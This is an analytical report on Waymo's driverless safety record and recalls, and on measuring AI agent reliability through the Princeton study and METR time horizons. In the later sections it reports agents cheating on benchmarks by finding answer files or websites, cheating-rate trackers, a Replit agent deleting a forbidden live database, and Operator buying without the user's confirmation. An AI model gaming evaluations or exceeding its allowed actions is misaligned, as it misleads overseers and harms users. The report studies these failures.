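By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes on surface streets (not freeways) with those human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The intervals are based on those counts and ignore uncertainty in the human rate, so they are slightly too narrow.

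| Worst result of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The figures for human drivers come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city. It counts every crash regardless of fault, including those that injure only people outside its car.

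Waymo raises the injury crash figure for human drivers on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. This correction favours Waymo, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

Other differences are harder to remove. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo does not adjust for the time of day because it lacks hourly figures for human driving. For a similar reason, it compares its cars with all drivers, not just sober ones. Newer cars have better safety features than the average car on the road. To account for this, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims from 25 million miles of Waymo driving with those for recent human-driven models. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than the newer cars and 92% fewer than cars in general.

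The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers over about 50 million miles. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, which nearly matches the company's own figure. For all crashes that a driver would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68%. It varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one, though on a small sample. IIHS could not do the same comparison for Waymo's competitors because they do not have to disclose their mileage.

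The number of crashes can rise even as the crash rate falls. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The company had put many more cars on the road, and the newspaper's later analysis found that crashes per million miles were falling. Of 186 crashes reported so far in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped.

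The crashes that remain differ in type from those of human drivers. Waymo's injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but its rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up nearly half of the total. If the driver behind is at fault, Waymo often can't prevent the crash by driving better.

Waymo's mileage has almost reached the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's table, but that figure assumes no deaths. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymos, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The first two happened before the end of June 2026. With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound is about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, twice the national rate. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance, but that rate includes rural roads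 and freeways, so it is only a rough guide to city streets.

Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths. The 95% reduction in serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely but does not guarantee it. The fatal crashes in San Francisco and Arizona are probably among the three serious ones in the table. If so, most of the remaining serious crashes are fatal.

The evidence on injuries, including serious ones, is now strong enough to settle the comparison between Waymo and human drivers on the streets where Waymo drives. It is not strong enough to do so for deaths, for snow, which these cities rarely get, or for freeways, where Waymo has too few miles. Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The cars' operational profile is therefore narrower than that of human drivers in general, so their record can't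 be assumed to apply to a new kind of road.

### School buses

In the US, drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car turned in front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued along its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that other incidents had already happened.

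In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release dated August 20, 2025. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the feature could make a car that had stopped for a school bus calculate that it was in the way and drive on.

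All 3,067 driverless cars ran the affected software. Waymo's engineers wrote a fix in October and installed it in every car between November 5 and 17, eight weeks after the first known incident. Waymo then filed a recall. For this kind of software, a recall is a formal notice, and no one has to bring in a car. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November after the update. On January 12, 2026, another Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. National Transportation Safety Board investigators found that five other vehicles had passed the same bus, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated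 after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

That incident had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. The software had recognised that it might need to wait, but a person gave it the wrong answer. A fix can remove one fault from every car and still leave other causes of the same failure.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix, while Waymo says it has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). The rate of incidents may well have fallen sharply, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and NHTSA's review came almost a year after the fix. But the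 count shows that the problem continued after the update.

### One mistake in every car

The overall crash record would not have revealed the school-bus fault. Driving two million miles a week at its current injury rate, Waymo's fleet would have about 1.3 injury crashes a week, compared with 7.5 for human drivers over the same distance. If a fault made its cars pass five stopped school buses a week, and one pass in 100 injured a child, the fleet would injure a child about every 20 weeks, but its advantage over human drivers would shrink by less than one percentage point.

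The fault could spread that far because every car runs the same software, so any of them can make the same mistake in the right conditions. When one person misunderstands the law on school buses, most other drivers don't share the mistake. Shared software also lets Waymo's engineers correct a fault in every car within days, which no one could do for several million human drivers.

Construction zones on freeways show both effects. On April 19, 2026, five Waymos drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the behaviour to software that failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated them all between June 16 and June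 29.

The problem returned in November, when three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the repeated entries an imminent hazard, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said the latest entries had caused no injuries or collisions.

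Flooded roads led to another recall. In May 2026, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged Waymo's notice for 3,791 vehicles whose software might slow down for standing water and then drive into it.

Sometimes the whole fleet meets the same difficult condition at once. During a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went out and Waymo's cars froze, blocking other traffic (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). This is a common-cause failure, in which a shared weakness makes many components fail together. Other drivers can go around one stalled car, but many stalled cars can obstruct a city when its roads are already in trouble. A remote-assistance team large enough for occasional questions may also have too few people when many cars need help at the same time.

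Waymo's crash comparison includes any collision with a stalled car, but not the traffic that stalled cars hold up. A hundred stalled cars could block junctions without changing the company's safety figures, as long as nobody hit them.

Frequent updates also complicate the record. Waymo combines miles from all its software releases because each release alone has too few. The combined figures are good evidence of the company's performance over several years but weaker evidence about a recent release, as the August 2025 update showed. Waymo relies on separate tests before it installs a new version.

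### Is better than average good enough?

Some researchers argue that regulators should allow driverless cars as soon as they are safer than the average human driver. Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* quotes Kalra, who co-wrote a RAND report that modelled this choice, as saying that early deployment could save hundreds of thousands of lives, perhaps half a million. These cars would still kill people, but fewer than human drivers would. They might also improve sooner, because developers learn from the miles the cars drive.

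Waymo's safety estimate is a strong argument against waiting for a perfect driverless car. When its fleet was driving about four million miles a week, the company estimated that the fleet was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days. If the estimate is right, replacing that fleet with human drivers for a year would lead to about 45 more such crashes.

A lower average crash rate is a weaker argument against limits on particular failures, because an average lets a large gain for one group offset a new danger to another. Fewer crashes at intersections do not protect a road worker from a car that drives through the cones, and the worker never chose to ride in it. Aircraft regulators deal with this by limiting each catastrophic failure condition separately, so a manufacturer can't make up for an unreliable rudder with better brakes.

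Specific limits can also let regulators require a correction before a child is hurt. Deaths are too rare to reveal quickly that a new release is dangerous, but a car that passes a stopped school bus commits a visible violation even if it hits nobody. Developers have a reason to accept such limits, because a serious crash could provoke a public backlash that stops the industry. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises this risk.

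The main difficulty is deciding how strict the limits should be. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were picking up or dropping off students, and Waymo refused. The company says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in the district, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo had at least two dozen by January 2026. Comparing those totals doesn't establish which is safer, because there are far more human drivers. Officials would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. If Waymo's rate is lower, a ban during school hours could replace its cars near the buses with more dangerous human drivers.

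The case for California's freeway ban is stronger. Waymo's evidence of fewer injuries comes from surface streets, where its cars are still allowed to drive, so the ban gives up little demonstrated benefit. It may still do harm if Waymo's cars are also safer on freeways, but they haven't driven enough miles there to tell. The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, so the company doesn't have to prove that its cars never fail.

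Waymo doesn't treat the average as sufficient. It says its crash comparison is not meant to establish how safe is safe enough. It judges that through a safety case, a structured argument, supported by tests, that the remaining risk is reasonable. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* reports that Waymo also stopped freeway driving in May, before the DMV imposed its ban, and extended the restriction to its other US markets in November. Waymo and Austin therefore disagree less about whether to limit specific failures than about who should set the limits and what evidence should be enough to lift them.

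## AI agents given the same task several times

An AI agent given the same instructions twice may fail the task the first time and succeed the second. Its accuracy does not show how often this happens.

### Two agents with 80% accuracy

Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 tasks many times, and both average 80% accuracy. Agent A solves the same 80 tasks every time and always fails the other 20. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt, regardless of its earlier results. The agents differ in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and in pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

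| Result over five attempts | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| At least one succeeds (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Most succeed (majority vote) | 80% | 94% |
| All succeed (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |

B's pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵ and its pass^5 is 0.8⁵. A majority vote is right if at least three of the five attempts are, which has a probability of 0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or about 0.94. As long as attempts are independent, any agent with 80% accuracy has a pass^5 between B's 33% and A's 80%. It can't be below 33% because an average of fifth powers is never lower than the fifth power of the average.

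A is easier to deploy. If its 20 failures have something in common, such as payments in a foreign currency, a shop can find the pattern in testing and send those requests to a person. B's failures have no such pattern. B would also give two customers with identical requests different decisions 32% of the time, which is hard to defend to the customer who loses out.

B is easier to improve because it can already do every task. A developer who can check the results only has to let it try again after a failure. This works well for a program that has to pass a set of tests, but badly for refunds, because an agent that tries five times may pay five times unless the attempts run on a copy of the shop's records. Retrying never helps A, so its developers have to change the model, its tools or its instructions, although they can reproduce each failure while they work on it.

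One more run through the 100 tasks would show which kind of agent one has. A's results would match its first run on all of them, while B's would match on about 68.

Real agents fall somewhere between the two. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI testing organisation METR, describes an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 that was likely to solve about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR runs each task six times. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent solved about a third all six times, failed another third all six times, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every task, all six runs would have agreed on only 3% of tasks, so it was much closer to A than to B. Six successes are still weak evidence that an agent will always succeed, because the 95% upper bound on its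 failure rate is still 39%.

### How the Princeton study measured reliability

The most thorough study of the problem so far comes from Princeton University, where Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. People typically answer more than 90% correctly. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline and talks to a simulated customer who wants to change or cancel a booking. The agent succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state.

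Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the model allowed it, the researchers turned off the random choice of words, so most of the remaining variation came from sources like rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is. They then repeated the tasks under three kinds of disturbance:

- They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reword each task in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried user.
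- They made some of the agent's tools fail, for example by timing out.
- They changed the format of data and tools, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 might appear as 2:00 PM.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the record of each run for rule violations, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

The study groups its measures into four dimensions. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

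| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and use similar resources | For outcomes, the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives tool faults, new formats and rewording | Accuracy with the disturbance ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
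| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches results | 1 − the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations) |

Outcome consistency is 1 for a task the agent completes on all five runs, 0.36 for one it completes on four, and 0.04 for one it completes on three. A task it fails all five times also scores 1. Because an agent that never solves anything is therefore perfectly consistent, consistency is useful only alongside accuracy.

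The predictability formula, known as the Brier score, rewards both calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success rate. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has perfect calibration and no discrimination.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

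### What improved and what didn't

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores of all 15 agents. The averages below, calculated from those scores, compare the five least accurate agents with the five most accurate.

| Measure | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| **Overall reliability** | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Same outcome | 0.71 | 0.81 |
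| Same types of action | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Same order of actions | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Similar use of resources | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Tool faults | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Changed formats | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Tasks without a violation | 85% | 97% |

The most accurate agents were still inconsistent. An outcome score of 0.81 means that between 20% and 30% of tasks had mixed results over five runs. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and this hardly changed as accuracy rose. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways and so varies more between runs. That variety may be welcome in brainstorming, but it makes the work harder to audit.

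Most agents coped well with tool faults, though the test was mild. According to the paper's pseudocode, the test program interferes with 20% of tool calls but retries each affected call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success on successive tries. An agent therefore gets an error on about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

Rewording the task reduced success more. A score of 0.89 means that an agent loses about one in nine of its successes when a user types carelessly. The losses were larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline agent on τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading often does no harm, but an agent searching the web for GAIA can start in the wrong direction and never recover.

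Calibration improved a great deal, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, but discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates the tasks it solves from those it fails, barely improved. A discrimination score of 0.67 means that, given one task the agent solved and one it failed, the agent was more confident about the solved one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying failures. An airline using an agent with good calibration but poor discrimination could estimate roughly how many bookings the agent will get wrong, but not which ones to check.

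The clearest success was in following rules. The most accurate agents broke a rule in 3% of tasks, compared with 15% for the least accurate, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind of violation.

### Why safety stays out of the average

The agents' scores support the concern that an overall average would hide rare disasters. One agent broke a rule in 6% of tasks, with violations of about medium severity on average, but still got a safety score of 0.97. Including safety in the overall average would have raised the scores of all 15 agents, even the one that broke a rule in a third of its tasks.

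Reporting safety separately only partly solves the problem, because the safety score is also an average. In that average, a hundred wrong refunds of a few dollars can outweigh one deleted database. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this, and another in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation. Anyone deciding whether to let an agent delete data or make purchases needs a list of its worst actions and how often each occurred, as aircraft regulators have for each catastrophic failure condition.

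### How well the conclusion holds up

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability. The reliability gains look small partly because a score that starts high has little room to grow, as with a rise from 0.73 to 0.85 compared with one from 33% to 77%. The results are more mixed when failures are counted. Between the two groups in the table, errors fell by 66% and tasks with a violation by 79%, so rule-following improved more than accuracy by this measure. The loss from rewording fell by only 27%, and differences in the order of actions by about 6%.

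Predictability accounts for 70% of the rise in the overall score, and some of that may just reflect higher accuracy. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence after every task. If its accuracy rises from 30% to 80%, its Brier-based score rises from 0.43 to 0.83, even though it is no better at telling which tasks it has failed. The measures are therefore less independent of accuracy than intended. But this supports the study's main conclusion, because the overall gain would be even smaller without that effect.

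The ranking of agents depends heavily on the weights. The agent with the highest overall score ranks third for consistent outcomes and tenth for handling reworded instructions. A company whose customers type on their phones might reasonably choose a different agent. The paper acknowledges that its weights are subjective and advises users to look at the measures that matter for their own application.

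They also acknowledge that two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and that they tested only one scaffold per benchmark. A scaffold is the program that connects a model to its tools and controls what the model sees at each step. A different scaffold might change the results. Turning off random word choice may also have made the agents look more reliable than they would be in normal use.

Errors in the benchmarks are a bigger concern. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found that 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks had wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions or similar faults. A wrong key marks a correct run as a failure every time, which makes an agent look less accurate and more overconfident than it is, and can make it look more consistent. The Princeton team therefore used only the other 26 tasks. Accuracy was higher on these than on the full set, and predictability and safety improved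 for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. With only 26 tasks, though, each one accounts for almost four percentage points.

Four outside readers noticed that the consistency formula in an early version of the study's own program gave zero to every task with mixed results. The formula used a standard correction for small samples, which made the variation 1.25 times the maximum it allowed for. The result was negative, and the program replaced it with zero. A task with four successes in five runs now scores 0.36, as intended, so agents look more consistent than they first did.

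The Princeton researchers also found three ways for agents to cheat on GAIA. Agents could open a file that contained the answers, recognise the benchmark from folder names, or look up the answers on a website that hosted them. In many cases they used the website. Agents also failed every task that involved an Excel file because a software component was missing. The general trend remained after the researchers fixed these problems for the final version, which makes the conclusion more credible. But the problems also show how much a reliability score can depend on details unrelated to the agent.

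### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Until agents solve every task, two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how safely a company can use them. Some people might still see no need to measure reliability separately and simply wait for accuracy to rise, because an agent that solved every task would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report 100% confidence each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for a perfect agent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

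Their data support this. Two agents had almost the same accuracy, but one was much closer to agent B. It had 50.3% accuracy and an outcome score of 0.55, which means its results were mixed on between 47% and 70% of tasks. The other had 52.8% accuracy and a score of 0.73, which means its results were mixed on between 28% and 42% of tasks.

The point about harder benchmarks is less convincing. A shop needs an agent that handles refunds reliably. If agents eventually handle 99.9% of refund requests correctly, it won't matter to the shop that they struggle with harder benchmarks researchers create later.

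Higher accuracy also narrows the range of possible behaviour. At 80% accuracy, pass^5 can be between 33% and 80%, but at 99% it must be between 95% and 99%, so the two kinds of agent differ very little. The difference grows again when the agent repeats the task more times. Over 100 attempts, an agent with 99% accuracy has between a 37% and a 99% chance of never failing a given task. Because better agents attract more use, companies may continue to encounter this difference as accuracy rises.

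Higher accuracy doesn't limit how severe the remaining failures are, and neither pass^k nor a consistency score measures severity. So the objection is fairly strong for consistency on routine tasks but weak for rare, harmful actions.

### Agents released since

The Princeton team's last additions included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026. They were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. On τ-bench, the newer models as a group improved slightly. Stronger models have come out since, and some of their developers and testers now report results over repeated runs.

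Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* counts a business task as solved only if an agent succeeds on all five runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 57.8% of tasks by this standard, the highest share among 28 models and almost eight percentage points above the next best. Toloka sells data and testing services to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that problems remain, but its standard is sensible for unattended work.

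OpenAI used the same standard for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). On a test of finding the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts. If the attempts were independent, its average accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5% to 91%.

A high benchmark score can also mislead in other ways. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

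An earlier round used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models averaged 65% in that round. These scores give partial credit, so they don't measure consistency. An article that meets two thirds of the requirements may save an editor hours, or it may contain an error that takes longer to find than the article would have taken to write.

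A model can also pass a check without doing the task, for example by finding the answer key. This is called reward hacking. Evaluators who look only at the final result count it as a success, so it can raise measured accuracy. METR therefore has people review suspicious runs and corrects the scores.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

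The differences between developers are encouraging because they suggest that capability does not inevitably lead to cheating. But Gray Swan warns that even a low rate adds up, because agents get many chances to cheat. With 50 chances a day, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would have a 33% chance of cheating at least once a day, and at a rate of 4.1% the chance would be 88%.

These rates may not carry over to other work. On CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, nearly three times the rate on Gray Swan's test, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. That was the lowest rate on CheatBench, where the next best model cheated 39% of the time, but four OpenAI models did better than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test. The two tests use different scenarios and not all the same models, so neither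 gives a rate that a company could apply to its own tasks. The rate also depends on how the company sets up its agent. Mantas Mazeika, who helped write CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction as simple as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control.

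## Success at 50%, 80% and 99% on long software tasks

An agent that is reliable on ten-minute jobs may still fail at one that takes a skilled person ten hours, because the longer job gives it more chances to make a mistake it can't undo.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task needs n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and the agent cannot repair any error. The whole task then succeeds with probability pⁿ.

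| Success per step | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task | Longest task at even odds | Longest task at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times as long with a 50% chance of success, from about 69 steps to 693. But 50% is a low standard. If a task has to succeed 99% of the time, the better agent can manage only ten steps. To complete a 693-step task that reliably, it could fail no more than about once in 69,000 steps.

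The formula underestimates the success rate of agents that correct their own mistakes. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none.

### How METR fits a time horizon

Steps are hard to count in real work, so METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. The 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizon does not measure how long an agent works.

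The method, as METR described it in March 2026, uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or uses an estimate if nobody has finished the task. An agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve to its results:

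chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the fit gave a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80% horizon at four hours. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

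METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), used longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is presumably the horizon at 50% success. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

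The trend is more trustworthy than any single time horizon. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, partly because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. Excluding the tasks METR had made public would have cut the estimate from 12 hours to just over seven. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human task times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

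Horizons also depend on the kind of work. When METR applied the method to tasks that an agent does by looking at a computer screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

### From 50% to 99%

In May 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate one success rate from another. It uses the hazard rate from survival analysis, which is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord suggested that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant for each minute a human would need to do the task. The agent's chance of success is then pⁿ, where p is its chance of getting through one of those minutes without failing and n is the number of minutes instead of the number of steps.

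Under this model, the 50% horizon works like a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. METR measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, which is close to the predicted ratio.

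People did not fit the model. METR's human testers had about a 50% success rate on tasks of 1.5 hours and still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A constant hazard rate would have left them with 0.4% after eight half-lives. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which understates the gap.)

Ord withdrew the model for agents in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This adds one number to the half-life model, the shape k:

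chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, usually near 0.6, and about 0.37 for the human testers. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that agents do better than the half-life model predicts on very long tasks and worse on short ones.

The table is based on a log-logistic curve, the kind METR fits, for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon set to a fifth of that, or 2 hours.

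| Curve | Success on a 20-hour task | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 25% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Log-logistic | 36% | 2 hours | 3 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 35% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 30 seconds |

The log-logistic and Weibull curves are almost identical at 20 hours and fairly close at 80%, but at 99% one horizon is about six times the other. Ord reports a twentyfold gap between the two curves that Hamilton actually fitted to METR's data. The log-logistic curve fitted slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He still concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

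A few results on easy tasks can also change the estimated horizons substantially. METR's formula puts the 99% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 19 seconds. METR then altered the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, and its 99% horizon would rise to about four minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. The logistic curve makes success on very short tasks almost certain, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower. That lowers the horizons at high success rates and raises the one at 50%.

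Records from real work also suggest that success falls more slowly as tasks get longer than it would under a constant hazard rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on tasks that the company's researchers assigned to agents. In October 2026, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under a constant hazard rate, doubling the length would have squared the success rate, to 21%.

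A Weibull curve through those two points has a k of about 0.44 and reaches 80% success at about 10 minutes. That is close to Naam's estimates of nine minutes for Google and, after an allowance for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes for OpenAI. But the same curve puts the 99% horizon at half a second, which is not a credible estimate.

The choice of tasks may partly explain why success declines slowly as tasks get longer. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI cautions that changes in what researchers delegate may account for part of the improvement since March. If researchers delegate a long task only when it looks easy, the success rate on long tasks will overstate the agents' ability.

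### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

Measuring a 99% horizon directly would avoid the choice of curve, but METR estimates that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths. The rule of three gives the same number, since 300 tasks without a failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 1%. METR's set had about 230 tasks across all lengths. If the 300 were too similar, they could leave out the kind of task the agent fails at in real use. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take.

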